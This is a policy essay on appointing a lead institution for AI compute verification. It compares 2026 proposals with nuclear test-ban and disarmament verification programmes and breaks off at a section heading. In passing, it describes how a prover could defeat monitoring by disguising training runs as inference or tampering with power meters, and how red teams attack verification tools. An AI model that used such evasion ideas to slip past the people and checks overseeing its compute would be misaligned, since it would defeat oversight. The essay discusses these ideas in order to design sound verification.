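# Designating a Lead Institution for Research on AI Compute Verification

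## What AI compute verification is and who works on it now

AI compute verification means checking what a company or government does with its AI chips without relying on its word. "Compute" is short for computing power, which in practice means the specialised processors in large data centres. Developers use them mainly for training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which a finished model answers requests. Limiting one kind of AI work without affecting the rest would require knowing which of these the chips were doing. A few small teams build tools to find out, which are mostly prototypes.

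In 2026, several authors urged governments to put one institution in charge of this research, to direct it at home and represent it abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, lead a consortium jointly with industry. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton proposed starting with a new team inside the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

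### Why rivals would need to check each other

Suppose two countries both believe it would be dangerous to let AI systems take over AI research, and both promise to hold back. Each still stands to gain money or military power if it continues while the other stops, so, as the Institute for Progress points out, each has a reason to announce restraint without practising it. Within one country, the threat of legal action may be enough to make companies follow a rule, but no court has similar power over the US and Chinese governments.

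Governments could strike only a crude deal today. The Institute expects that they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. A shutdown would also stop the uses of AI that neither side objects to, so governments would give up a lot by agreeing to one. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey whose author disclaims expertise, says that verification tools would let data centres turn back on during a pause on training (David (in Somerville), 2026).

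Verification can widen the range of deals open to parties who already want one, but better tools would not persuade an unwilling party to negotiate. The case for mutual monitoring in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* depends on both sides expecting the competition to continue and neither being confident that a temporary lead would last. A state that expected its lead to become decisive would have little reason to give its rival warning.

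### One promise, taken apart

Amodo, the Sheffield engineering company that Milton runs, gives several sample claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. One is that a particular data centre does only inference, meaning that it runs finished models and trains no new ones. The data centre's operator is the prover, and the foreign government that wants to check the claim, or an inspectorate acting for it, is the verifier. Under a treaty, each country would be the prover for its own chips and the verifier for the other side's.

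A claim has to be specific enough to be judged true or false, and this one isn't yet. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software adjusts it according to the results. Much of that computing is inference, so the parties would have to agree on whether it counts as training. The claim also doesn't cover a company that runs a finished model as an automated researcher, although automated research worries many of the people now asking for limits. Amodo lists a different claim for that case, which is that the model in use is a specific one that has passed agreed tests.

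The verifier then needs evidence, and one possible source is electricity use. Training on thousands of chips produces large, synchronised peaks in power draw, while inference can draw less power and do so more evenly. The Institute for Progress cites early evidence that sorting workloads by such signals may be trivial when nobody is hiding anything. A cheating prover could reshape a training run so that its power use resembled inference, or tamper with the meter. The Institute considers it an open question whether power metering would still work in such cases, though it thinks keeping up the disguise may take substantial resources.

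Even an honest prover has reason to limit inspections, because its computers hold customers' data, trade secrets and model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the finished model), and the verifier is a rival. An inspector with full access could settle the claim far more easily, but no operator would grant a rival that access. Amodo wants the parties to define a narrow set of facts that outsiders can check while everything else stays hidden. That may be hard to achieve in full. *Proving the Negative* warns that every additional measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value, and that efforts to limit the exposure leave doubt.

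A true claim about one data centre proves nothing about an undeclared one. The Institute for Progress would have intelligence agencies search for hidden facilities using satellite images, infrared sensing, intercepted communications and chip sales records.

### Why the checks fall on chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, the Board includes claims about how a developer trained a model, which safety tests it ran, and how much computing it used and for what. Inspecting the model's inner workings would do little to verify many of these claims. Developers themselves struggle to establish many properties of their own models, and the Board judges current methods for interpreting a model's inner workings inadequate for proving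 anything reliably to an outsider.

AI models are harder to inspect than missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by their neutron readings. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), a model's weights and code give off no comparable signal. The chips that run the model are easier to inspect because they take up space, draw power and are made in factories.

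The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for starting with compute. It is necessary, because frontier training takes huge amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large-scale development needs big clusters that are hard to conceal. It is excludable, meaning that someone can withhold it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. It is quantifiable in operations per second, memory or the connections between devices. Its production is also concentrated, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the consent of relatively few firms.

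Some of these reasons are firmer than others. Compute is necessary, but the amount needed for a given result keeps falling. The Institute for Progress reports that the efficiency of training compute may be rising at least tenfold a year, in which case a limit that catches a dangerous capability this year could miss it next year. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* compares a cap on computing power to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Verified facts about chips are therefore evidence of the effort that went into a model, and only indirectly of what the model can do. Excludability also creates a political problem, because some countries already use it against others through export controls. The Board warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, which defeats checks that depend on where the chips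 are.

The experts the Board consulted disagreed widely about whether mechanisms in computing hardware could be made to satisfy rival states. The most optimistic estimated that this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible. The Board itself thinks that sophisticated on-chip tools would take a few years to develop and install widely, and that verification would have to start with simpler means such as self-reporting and tamper-resistant records.

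### Who asked for these tools in 2026

Much of the new demand came from the companies that would be checked. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. Anthropic disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

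On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people signed on the first day; by early August the software developer Simon Willison put the number at 1,324. The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development here means AI systems designing and training their successors.

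Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause at the time but wanted the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The lab employees' request does not use the word "verification", but the need for it follows fairly naturally from their reasoning. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces their argument that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A company or country in that position will want to check that its rivals are slowing down too. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and bind every company at once. Still, "governance tools" could as easily mean risk thresholds or reporting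 rules, and the Institute for Progress complains that the request is general enough to cover many different policies. Milton reads it as a call for verification technology, which his company develops.

The companies' later statements are somewhat more specific. Milton reported in August that both Anthropic and OpenAI had expressed interest in verification, without giving details. In November Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a given reply. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". Pacing is a secondary use, however, and in the same announcement Anthropic also offers the proofs for consumer products and companies' internal security.

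People outside the companies have asked for verification more plainly. In September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify independently. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every workload and publish how they divide their computing power. In their example, a company that paces itself cuts the share for research on new capabilities from 66% to 20%. They concede that their baseline method, which starts from the companies' own logs, is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think further auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

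### How many people do the work, and what they have spent

The available figures date from August 2026 and come from two sources, each with a case to make.

| Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Barely 50 people | People working on technical AI verification worldwide, "by some optimistic measures" | Institute for Progress |
| About 15 people | Full-time engineers worldwide | Milton |
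| Fewer than 12 projects | Verification projects of any size | Milton |
| Fewer than 3 projects | Research and development projects with more than five full-time staff | Milton |
| Under £15 million, perhaps £5–10 million | All spending to date on technical research and development focused on international coordination | Milton |

The two head counts are compatible, since an academic cryptographer who spends a day a week on the subject could be among the 50 but would not be among the 15. But neither source explains its method or lists the people it counted, so nobody can reconcile the figures exactly. The counts are also not fully independent, since the Institute for Progress thanks Milton for comments on its report.

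Milton acknowledges his interest, writing that he is "talking our own book". His company could benefit from the grants he recommends, and a field that looks small strengthens his argument that a £10 million project would put Britain in the lead. The Institute is arguing for a new consortium, and a neglected field strengthens that argument too, so neither had much reason to count generously. However, someone who runs one of fewer than a dozen projects is well placed to know about the others, and even if both sources missed half the field, the total would be about a hundred people.

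Milton's spending figure uses a narrow definition. It leaves out commercial work that verification could borrow, such as Nvidia's Confidential Computing, a feature that lets a chip report securely on the code it is running. It would also leave out the industry-funded ZPrize competitions, which paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the fact proved. A count of everything useful to verification would be much higher. But the total under Milton's definition is small. The Institute for Progress thinks that one ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which could be more than the field has ever spent.

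The teams include Amodo and Lucid Computing. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that re-runs samples of declared work to check whether the results match. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates servers on which a government-funded red team tries to defeat verification tools and publishes its findings, including failures. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built another tool, FlashProve, with collaborators at EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and released the code for anyone to use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Its overhead is about 72 times per GPU, which is far too high for routine use. Because FlashProve came after the August head counts, those counts are probably a little low by now, although it is unclear whether Milton would include a team whose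 tool also serves ordinary customers.

### Why nobody has taken responsibility

The Institute for Progress observes that no organisation has a mandate to ensure verification tools are ready if governments need them soon. Milton describes a first-mover problem combined with a bystander effect, in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies want the tools and developers describe them in blog posts, but about 15 engineers are building them.

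Incentives explain much of this. A company that built the tools would pay for them alone, but its competitors would benefit equally from a deal that held everyone to the same limits. It would also have to take engineers off work that keeps it competitive. 80,000 Hours notes that each week a company holds back lets its rivals win customers, investors and researchers, and that OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Countries face similar incentives. A country would pay for tools that its rivals could also use, and the tools would repay the expense only if governments reached an agreement, which may never happen.

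The Institute for Progress thinks the technology is too far from commercial use for industry to develop without help. Milton is more hopeful, and expects that suppliers could become very valuable if every AI data centre ends up needing their products. Much depends on which claim is being verified. A customer may well pay to know that the model answering its questions is the one it ordered, because a provider could quietly substitute something cheaper, a problem FlashProve addresses. It is hard to think of a customer who would pay for proof that a data centre in a rival country is not secretly training a model. Private investors will therefore probably fund some of what a treaty would need, but not the parts that only governments want.

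Choosing which claims to verify is also a circular problem. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. But governments can hardly choose claims sensibly without knowing which ones can be checked. Someone has to name the claims first, knowing that a few may turn out to be uncheckable. The first task the Institute for Progress lists for the proposed consortium is to decide what its members want to be able to verify, and by when.

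## How governments organised research on nuclear verification

Governments have paid for verification research before they had a treaty to verify, mostly in nuclear arms control. Five programmes since 1959 have organised this research in different ways.

| Programme | Who led it | Task | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vela, from 1959 | ARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense | Detecting other countries' nuclear tests | Methods for telling explosions from earthquakes |
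| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | Scientists from East and West under a Swedish chair | Designing an international seismic network | The core of the test-ban monitoring system |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | The US and Soviet governments | Comparing two ways to measure an explosion | Ratification of a 1974 treaty |
| UK-Norway Initiative, from 2007 | Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory and Norwegian institutes | Checking the dismantling of warheads | A prototype instrument and trial inspections |
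| International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, from 2014 | The US State Department and a non-profit | The same, with more than 25 countries | Joint exercises, but no treaty |

### Project Vela and the money for seismology

In the summer of 1958, American, Soviet and British scientists met in Geneva to discuss how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that instruments could readily detect explosions in the air or the sea. A deep underground explosion can be detected only through seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) points out that the experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion. The only test they accepted for distinguishing explosions from earthquakes was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so every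 station should record an upward first movement, whereas an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. Background noise often hides the first movement.

A US government panel led by Lloyd Berkner recommended in March 1959 that the country spend about $18 million a year on better instruments and research, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. Until then, national support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. That September the Department of Defense gave the task to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), and Project Vela began. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the project aimed to detect smaller explosions, identify them reliably, and develop techniques for inspecting suspicious sites.

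ARPA mostly paid others to do the work. Its first order for the programme funded the Air Force. *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961) describes a seismic effort that involved several government departments, universities and companies and invited proposals from organisations at home and abroad. Spending rose from $10 million in the first fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next (roughly $700 million at today's prices). By comparison, Milton puts all spending to date on AI verification research for international coordination at under £15 million.

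The money paid for, among other things, a worldwide network of about 125 standardised seismograph stations. Better data soon led American experts to cut their estimate of the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40. At the time, they associated that magnitude with a 20-kiloton explosion. The method that eventually worked for telling earthquakes from explosions compares surface waves with waves that travel through the earth's deep interior. When the deep waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are much stronger than an explosion's, on average more than six times stronger in Nevada. Seismologists noticed this difference in the early 1960s, too late to affect the negotiations. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the end of the decade, monitoring had reached the standard that the United States had wanted in 1963.

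ARPA worked on the subject for 37 years, but its budgets swung widely. The National Research Council gives figures, not adjusted for inflation, of $31 million for seismic research in 1970, $8 million in 1979 and $18 million in 1982. Under a 1968 agreement, ARPA also paid for a large array of seismometers in Norway, run by the research institute NORSAR, but it cut the array back in 1976. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, recounts that the institute's staff and American colleagues then designed a smaller type of array that became a model for other countries. In the 1990s, a US programme for university researchers had budget trouble every year, and many leading seismologists chose not to take part. AI engineers presumably have better-paid alternatives than seismologists did, so a lead institution with unsteady funding could lose even more of the people it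 needs.

American scientists also studied how a country could cheat on a test ban. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Soviet delegation in Geneva asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend time and money on ways around it. The Berkner panel thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic, and the engineering proved difficult. Planners of one Vela experiment allowed a year and $3.2 million to prepare a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun to build it. Red teams that attack AI verification tools may cause a similar problem, because opponents of a deal can cite a theoretical attack immediately, while learning how hard it is to carry out may take years.

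### Three inspections or seven

Seismologists could not identify every suspicious event, so the United States wanted to inspect some of them on site. The Soviet Union saw inspections as an opportunity for spying. In 1961 the United States asked for twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963, according to War on the Rocks, it was asking for seven and Nikita Khrushchev was offering three. Richards and Zavales report that in letters exchanged slightly earlier, Kennedy asked for eight to ten and Khrushchev offered two or three. They also report a separate deadlock, again at seven against three, over unmanned seismic stations.

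Science could supply only part of the answer. Data from Vela suggested that the Soviet Union would have only about 10 to 15 events a year above magnitude 4.75 that nobody could identify from a distance. But seismology could not determine how many of those events a government must be able to inspect to deter cheating, or how much spying it should accept in return. An American proposal of 1960 had suggested inspecting about 30% of unidentified events because its drafters felt that this would deter cheating, which was a guess about Soviet behaviour. Richards and Zavales see the same difficulty in the expert panels of the time, which began by estimating how well monitoring would work and ended up judging whether that was good enough.

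The two sides never agreed on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground tests, which were the kind that called for inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

Poor estimates had made agreement harder. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure was about zero. Even so, better seismology might not have produced a complete ban. Richards and Zavales report that Congress appeared to lack the votes for one, whatever number the two leaders agreed on.

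### A standing group in Geneva

Experts kept meeting in Geneva during the following decade but achieved little. After a session in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce concrete results. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. In July 1976, after Sweden had submitted papers on the idea, the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE). Console, who was a member for Italy, describes what followed the 1973 session in *The GSE Story* (2025).

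The group had a narrow mandate to specify a network of seismic stations, the links that would carry their data and the centres that would analyse it. It was not asked to decide whether a test ban was desirable or how many inspections would be enough. Its early participants included the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan. The chair was Swedish, and Frode Ringdal of Norway served as scientific secretary for all twenty years of the group's work.

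The group ran three worldwide tests. In the first, in 1984, stations sent brief summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mainly over the communication network of the world's weather services. In the second, in 1991, they also sent full recordings. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results of these two tests. The third test ran from 1995 to 2000 and used a single prototype data centre in Arlington, with more than 50 countries contributing stations, data or staff. Because the signals came mainly from natural earthquakes, governments could find out whether their systems worked together without revealing anything about their weapons.

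The group had been working for 18 years when negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which ran from 1994 to 1996, began. Ringdal and colleagues say that the negotiators drew heavily on its results, and the software from Arlington later went to the treaty's data centre in Vienna. These accounts come from former members, who could be expected to think well of the group, but much of what it tested is visible in the system the treaty organisation now runs.

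ARPA had built up the Arlington centre, so a major funder and the convener were separate bodies. This was probably an advantage, because a Swedish scientist could chair a group that included Moscow more easily than a US military agency could, and ARPA had money that the conference lacked.

The treaty also dealt, at least in part, with the problem that the negotiators of 1963 could not solve. It does this by having its secretariat collect and analyse data while each member state decides for itself whether an event was a violation. The monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The treaty has never entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

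### Each side measures the other's bomb

An earlier agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. By 1988 the US Senate had not approved it, partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet explosions. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes the two rival methods. The Soviet government wanted to rely on distant seismometers, which US officials said could be wrong by as much as 100%. The US government preferred to bury a cable a few yards from the bomb. The shock wave destroys the cable from the near end, and scientists calculate the size of the blast from how fast the cable shortens. The cable method was more accurate, but it required foreign technicians to work inside a nuclear test site.

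The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had already tried a less intrusive version. It recruited university scientists to run joint seismic experiments with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Nevada and Kazakhstan, using conventional explosives.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported that the American and Soviet governments could not agree on a method for measuring nuclear explosions, so in December 1987 they decided to allow either of two methods. Specialists from both countries' nuclear weapons laboratories had come to Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, and the solution was to explode one bomb in each country and let both teams measure each explosion.

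The rules for the experiment filled 105 pages. Forty-five Soviet staff worked at the Nevada Test Site, in a trailer camp behind an orange plastic fence that Americans could cross only by invitation. Each side gave the other data on five past explosions, along with rock samples from its test site. In July 1988 Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and soil and rock samples in crates that three members of the American team had packed. The State Department said the three would not go back, and the experiment continued. The Nevada explosion on 17 August cost about $25 million, well within the range for an ordinary test, and the Soviet one followed in September. The threshold treaty was ratified in 1990.

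Neither host was neutral. The US administration said it hoped the results would lead Moscow to accept routine use of the American cable method (Reagan Library, 1988). Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, and other participants have said similar things. These participants were looking back on a success, and relations had been improving since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The experiment probably removed a technical objection to a treaty that both governments already wanted.

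### Practising on warheads that nobody had agreed to dismantle

Britain had begun to rehearse inspections at about the same time. From 1988 to 1990 it held mock inspections for the chemical weapons treaty that governments were then negotiating. Milton offers these as a model for AI data centres because they tested whether a sensitive site could prove its compliance without revealing its secrets. Although they had nothing to do with nuclear arms control, *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) traces the Atomic Weapons Establishment's first real experience of verification to a practice inspection of this kind.

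In 2005 Britain offered to research verification with any interested state that had no nuclear weapons, and by 2007 Norway had joined it. The British defence ministry and the Norwegian foreign ministry oversaw the research, which was done by the Atomic Weapons Establishment and four Norwegian laboratories. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation, also took part in the early work. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* calls this the first attempt by a nuclear-armed state, a state without nuclear weapons and an independent organisation to do such research together. International law forbids Britain to help Norway acquire nuclear weapons, so the partners faced a problem that any wider disarmament treaty would also pose, which was how to satisfy inspectors without revealing how a warhead works.

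Norway and the United Kingdom invented two countries, nuclear-armed Torland and non-nuclear Luvania, and practised inspections between them. In 2008 and 2009 Norway hosted and played the nuclear power. In December 2010 the two swapped roles, and Norwegians inspected a building at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. The two governments' *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts of the 2010 inspection withheld building plans, described the storage area ambiguously and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. The inspectors could not tell whether material could be smuggled out, or whether their seals and radiation detector would work. Fire and explosives rules also restricted them more than they had expected. The two governments concluded that a host should work out in advance why each piece of information is secret, because some of it could safely be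 shared, and that agreed written procedures are a better safeguard than the host's cooperation.

The partners also built an "information barrier", a device that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes a test. Theirs checks whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, without revealing the composition. The device could not depend on British secrets because Norwegians helped to design it. After eight years it worked on real plutonium in the laboratory, but the partners were still studying how to interpret a reading from an unknown object in the field. Norway's position as an outsider was as useful as its engineers, because the device would have proved very little if it had satisfied only British scientists.

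Plant is sceptical about some of the motives for this research. The Labour government wanted to keep Britain's nuclear weapons, but more than a quarter of its own MPs voted against that policy in March 2007. Verification research gave the leadership some disarmament work to point to. Plant does not think this was the whole explanation, but notes that Britain's own warhead reductions were unverified and that the country had joined only one nuclear arms control agreement, the test-ban treaty. A government can use even technically sound research to put off harder decisions.

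The United States extended the work to a larger group in December 2014 by launching the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). The State Department runs it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington. Pairs of countries, such as Australia and Poland, chaired its three working groups, which dealt with monitoring aims, on-site inspections and technology. Bieniawski's *IPNDV Working Group Meetings Report* explains that all three groups used the same scenario, the dismantling of one imaginary weapon, so that their work would fit together. From 2018 the partnership moved on to practical trials. Germany and France ran an exercise on checking that nobody removes nuclear material during dismantling, and members tested detection methods at Chalk River in Canada.

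China and Russia observed the partnership's first phase but did not join the second, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The partnership was therefore developing procedures without two of the countries that would matter most to a future treaty. NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* reports that members later wanted to explore verification in hostile environments, which suggests that their exercises had mostly assumed a cooperative host. The European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* lists among the partnership's lessons that absolute confidence is unattainable and that confidence must be built through many checks over a long period.

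### What the successful programmes shared

The test-ban monitoring system is the clearest success of the five. It had a patient funder and a standing group of experts, and both outlasted several rounds of failed diplomacy. The first explosion of the Joint Verification Experiment came only eleven months after the agreement in principle in September 1987, but the experiment compared methods that scientists had spent years developing.

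A neutral convener seems to have helped when many countries were involved. Sweden was able to keep both blocs meeting for twenty years. A neutral convener was less important in 1988, when two rivals wanted the same result and could watch each other.

Shared exercises were useful in nearly every case, often because they exposed mundane problems that nobody had planned for, such as fire regulations and incompatible data formats. These problems can stop an inspection just as a flaw in the physics can.

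None of these programmes gave a single institution every task. ARPA paid for research but did not conduct the negotiations. The Geneva group designed a system and left diplomats to decide whether to use it. Britain's weapons laboratory did technical work under a ministry. Proposals for a single institution to direct AI verification research at home and represent it abroad would combine jobs that governments have usually kept separate. Combining them might save time, but the nuclear record gives little evidence on whether it would.

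This history also gives little reason to think that good organisation produces treaties. Ringdal and colleagues attribute the test-ban negotiations to a political opportunity after the Cold War. The Geneva group made sure that a workable design was ready when that opportunity came.

### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

Governments owned the nuclear test sites and weapons laboratories and could open them to foreign visitors. Companies own most of the chips that matter for AI, and they have to consider their customers and competitors. The precedents for inspecting private industry are mixed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects commercial chemical plants, and a member state cannot refuse a short-notice inspection. But *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for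 the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The British mock inspections are of limited help here because those Plant cites took place at government facilities.

AI also changes much faster. A seismic record from 1965 is still useful, and a given ratio of plutonium isotopes means the same thing every year. AI developers change their software from month to month, so a tool that recognises today's training methods may miss next year's. An article in War on the Rocks adds that AI can help analyse monitoring data but can also help a cheat evade monitoring, and that a rival could keep the data and extract more from it later with better systems. An AI verification programme would need to keep retesting its tools, whereas Vela's scientists could mostly build on what they already knew.

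Another difference is that seismic waves cross borders, so American and Norwegian scientists could study Soviet explosions without Soviet permission. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, researchers checked NORSAR's data against US and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had recorded every Soviet explosion. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but most evidence about what its chips are doing stays inside the building.

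AI verification researchers can get the technology they study more easily than nuclear researchers could. Norway could never have bought a warhead to practise on, so it had to start with substitute materials. An AI verification team can buy or rent many of the same chips that the leading companies use, run ordinary training jobs on them and try to disguise one of the jobs as something else. It can also repeat the experiment the next day, which no nuclear test programme could do.

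Time may be the greatest difficulty. Vela took most of a decade to reach the standard that negotiators had wanted in 1963, and the Geneva group had 18 years to prepare. The AI company employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 were worried about systems that might soon automate AI research. More money could shorten the work. Vela's budget grew more than sixfold in about a year, but the method that finally separated explosions from earthquakes came too late for the 1963 treaty.

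## Setting the mandate and choosing the institution

No existing body suits every job the 2026 proposals would give a single lead institution. A government therefore has to decide what its lead institution is for before it can choose one sensibly.

### What the lead would do

The Institute for Progress's proposal for an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) has the fullest list of duties. AIVEC would be a partnership of AI companies, philanthropic donors and the US government, and CAISI would lead it jointly with industry. Milton wants a smaller team inside AISI to do much of the same work for Britain.

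| Duty | AIVEC | Team in AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting target claims | Decide what members want to verify, and by when | Ask AI developers which projects they most want completed |
| Keeping a technical roadmap | Plan the technologies and check that they are on schedule | Turn the developers' priorities into a research agenda |
| Directing grants | Pay technical teams directly | Run early grant rounds, perhaps with other funders |
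| Arranging hardware and tests | Coordinate testbeds, prizes and a verifiable data centre | Host joint experiments with companies and governments |
| Advising negotiators | Inform talks about possible agreements | Keep experts inside government who understand the tools |
| Being the contact abroad | Left to CAISI and other national institutes | Speak for Britain in international discussions |

The rest of the work depends on the target claims. Showing that a data centre does only inference might involve studying its power use and network traffic, while showing which model is running might involve work on cryptographic proofs. The lead needs to hear from companies about which checks they could tolerate and from diplomats about which promises another government might accept, and it needs the authority to choose the claims when they disagree.

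The Institute for Progress leaves AIVEC's legal form open but insists that the consortium have the power to conduct, fund and direct research. A body that only convened meetings could not stop a failing project or move its money to a better one. The proposal does not specify who would prevail if CAISI and the companies disagreed about a target. For example, a company might be willing to prove which model it is running but reluctant to prove that it is not training a new one. A government that adopts the plan should probably give officials the final say over which claims to target.

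### Jobs to keep elsewhere

A regulator is poorly suited to this work because people who build verification tools need companies to show them how their data centres operate, including the weak points, and companies will show less to officials who can later fine them or hold up a product. American bills could nevertheless combine the roles. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a draft law, the Great American AI Act, under which CAISI would license the private organisations that audit AI models. Another bill, introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release and generally to act on the agency's recommendations before releasing them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

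The drawback of separation is that a lead institution with no powers depends on goodwill. Transformer points out that no company or federal agency has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that its tests seem to have had little influence when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. It may be enough for the lead to advise another agency that holds the powers.

The lead institution also should not search for undeclared data centres, a task the Institute for Progress assigns to intelligence agencies, because a foreign government will hesitate to let a verification team into its buildings if the same organisation recruits spies there. Soviet negotiators raised that objection to seismic inspections for years.

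The lead should also avoid evaluating its own work. Milton suggests that AISI start as an outside reviewer of existing pilots, including the one his company is building in Sheffield, and test whether the tools detect training disguised as inference. AISI would later fund such groups and build tools itself. Someone else would then have to run these adversarial tests, because AISI would otherwise be judging its own grant-holders and designs. The Institute for Progress wants intelligence services and other top-tier specialists to attack AIVEC's verifiable data centre, which would give them a role in verification without putting them in charge of it.

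Negotiation itself belongs with diplomats, who would have to decide how many missed violations are acceptable, as they did for nuclear tests.

### Nobody had the job by December 2026

The Institute for Progress found in August 2026 that no organisation had a mandate to get verification tools ready. Little seems to have changed since. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was renamed CAISSI in the autumn, though the verification proposals all use the old name. In late November, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed six entries in its official remit, covering voluntary standards, tests of American and foreign models, searches for backdoors in foreign systems, coordination with other agencies and representation abroad. The remit does not include checking how somebody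 uses their chips. Neither do the five focus areas that NIST (2026) gave for CAISI in March, which include protecting American AI from adversaries and tracking competition with China.

The White House has since created its own coordinating body. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the group answers directly to the president and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Its stated task is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and the announcement did not mention verification.

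A British funding package in October 2026 included an extra £120 million for AISI, which Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says is for testing and research. AISI could spend part of it on verification, but the announcement did not create the team that Milton had proposed in August. No government appears to have publicly assigned the task by December 2026. A classified programme could exist, but it could not serve as the contact for foreign governments.

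### Four ways to appoint a lead

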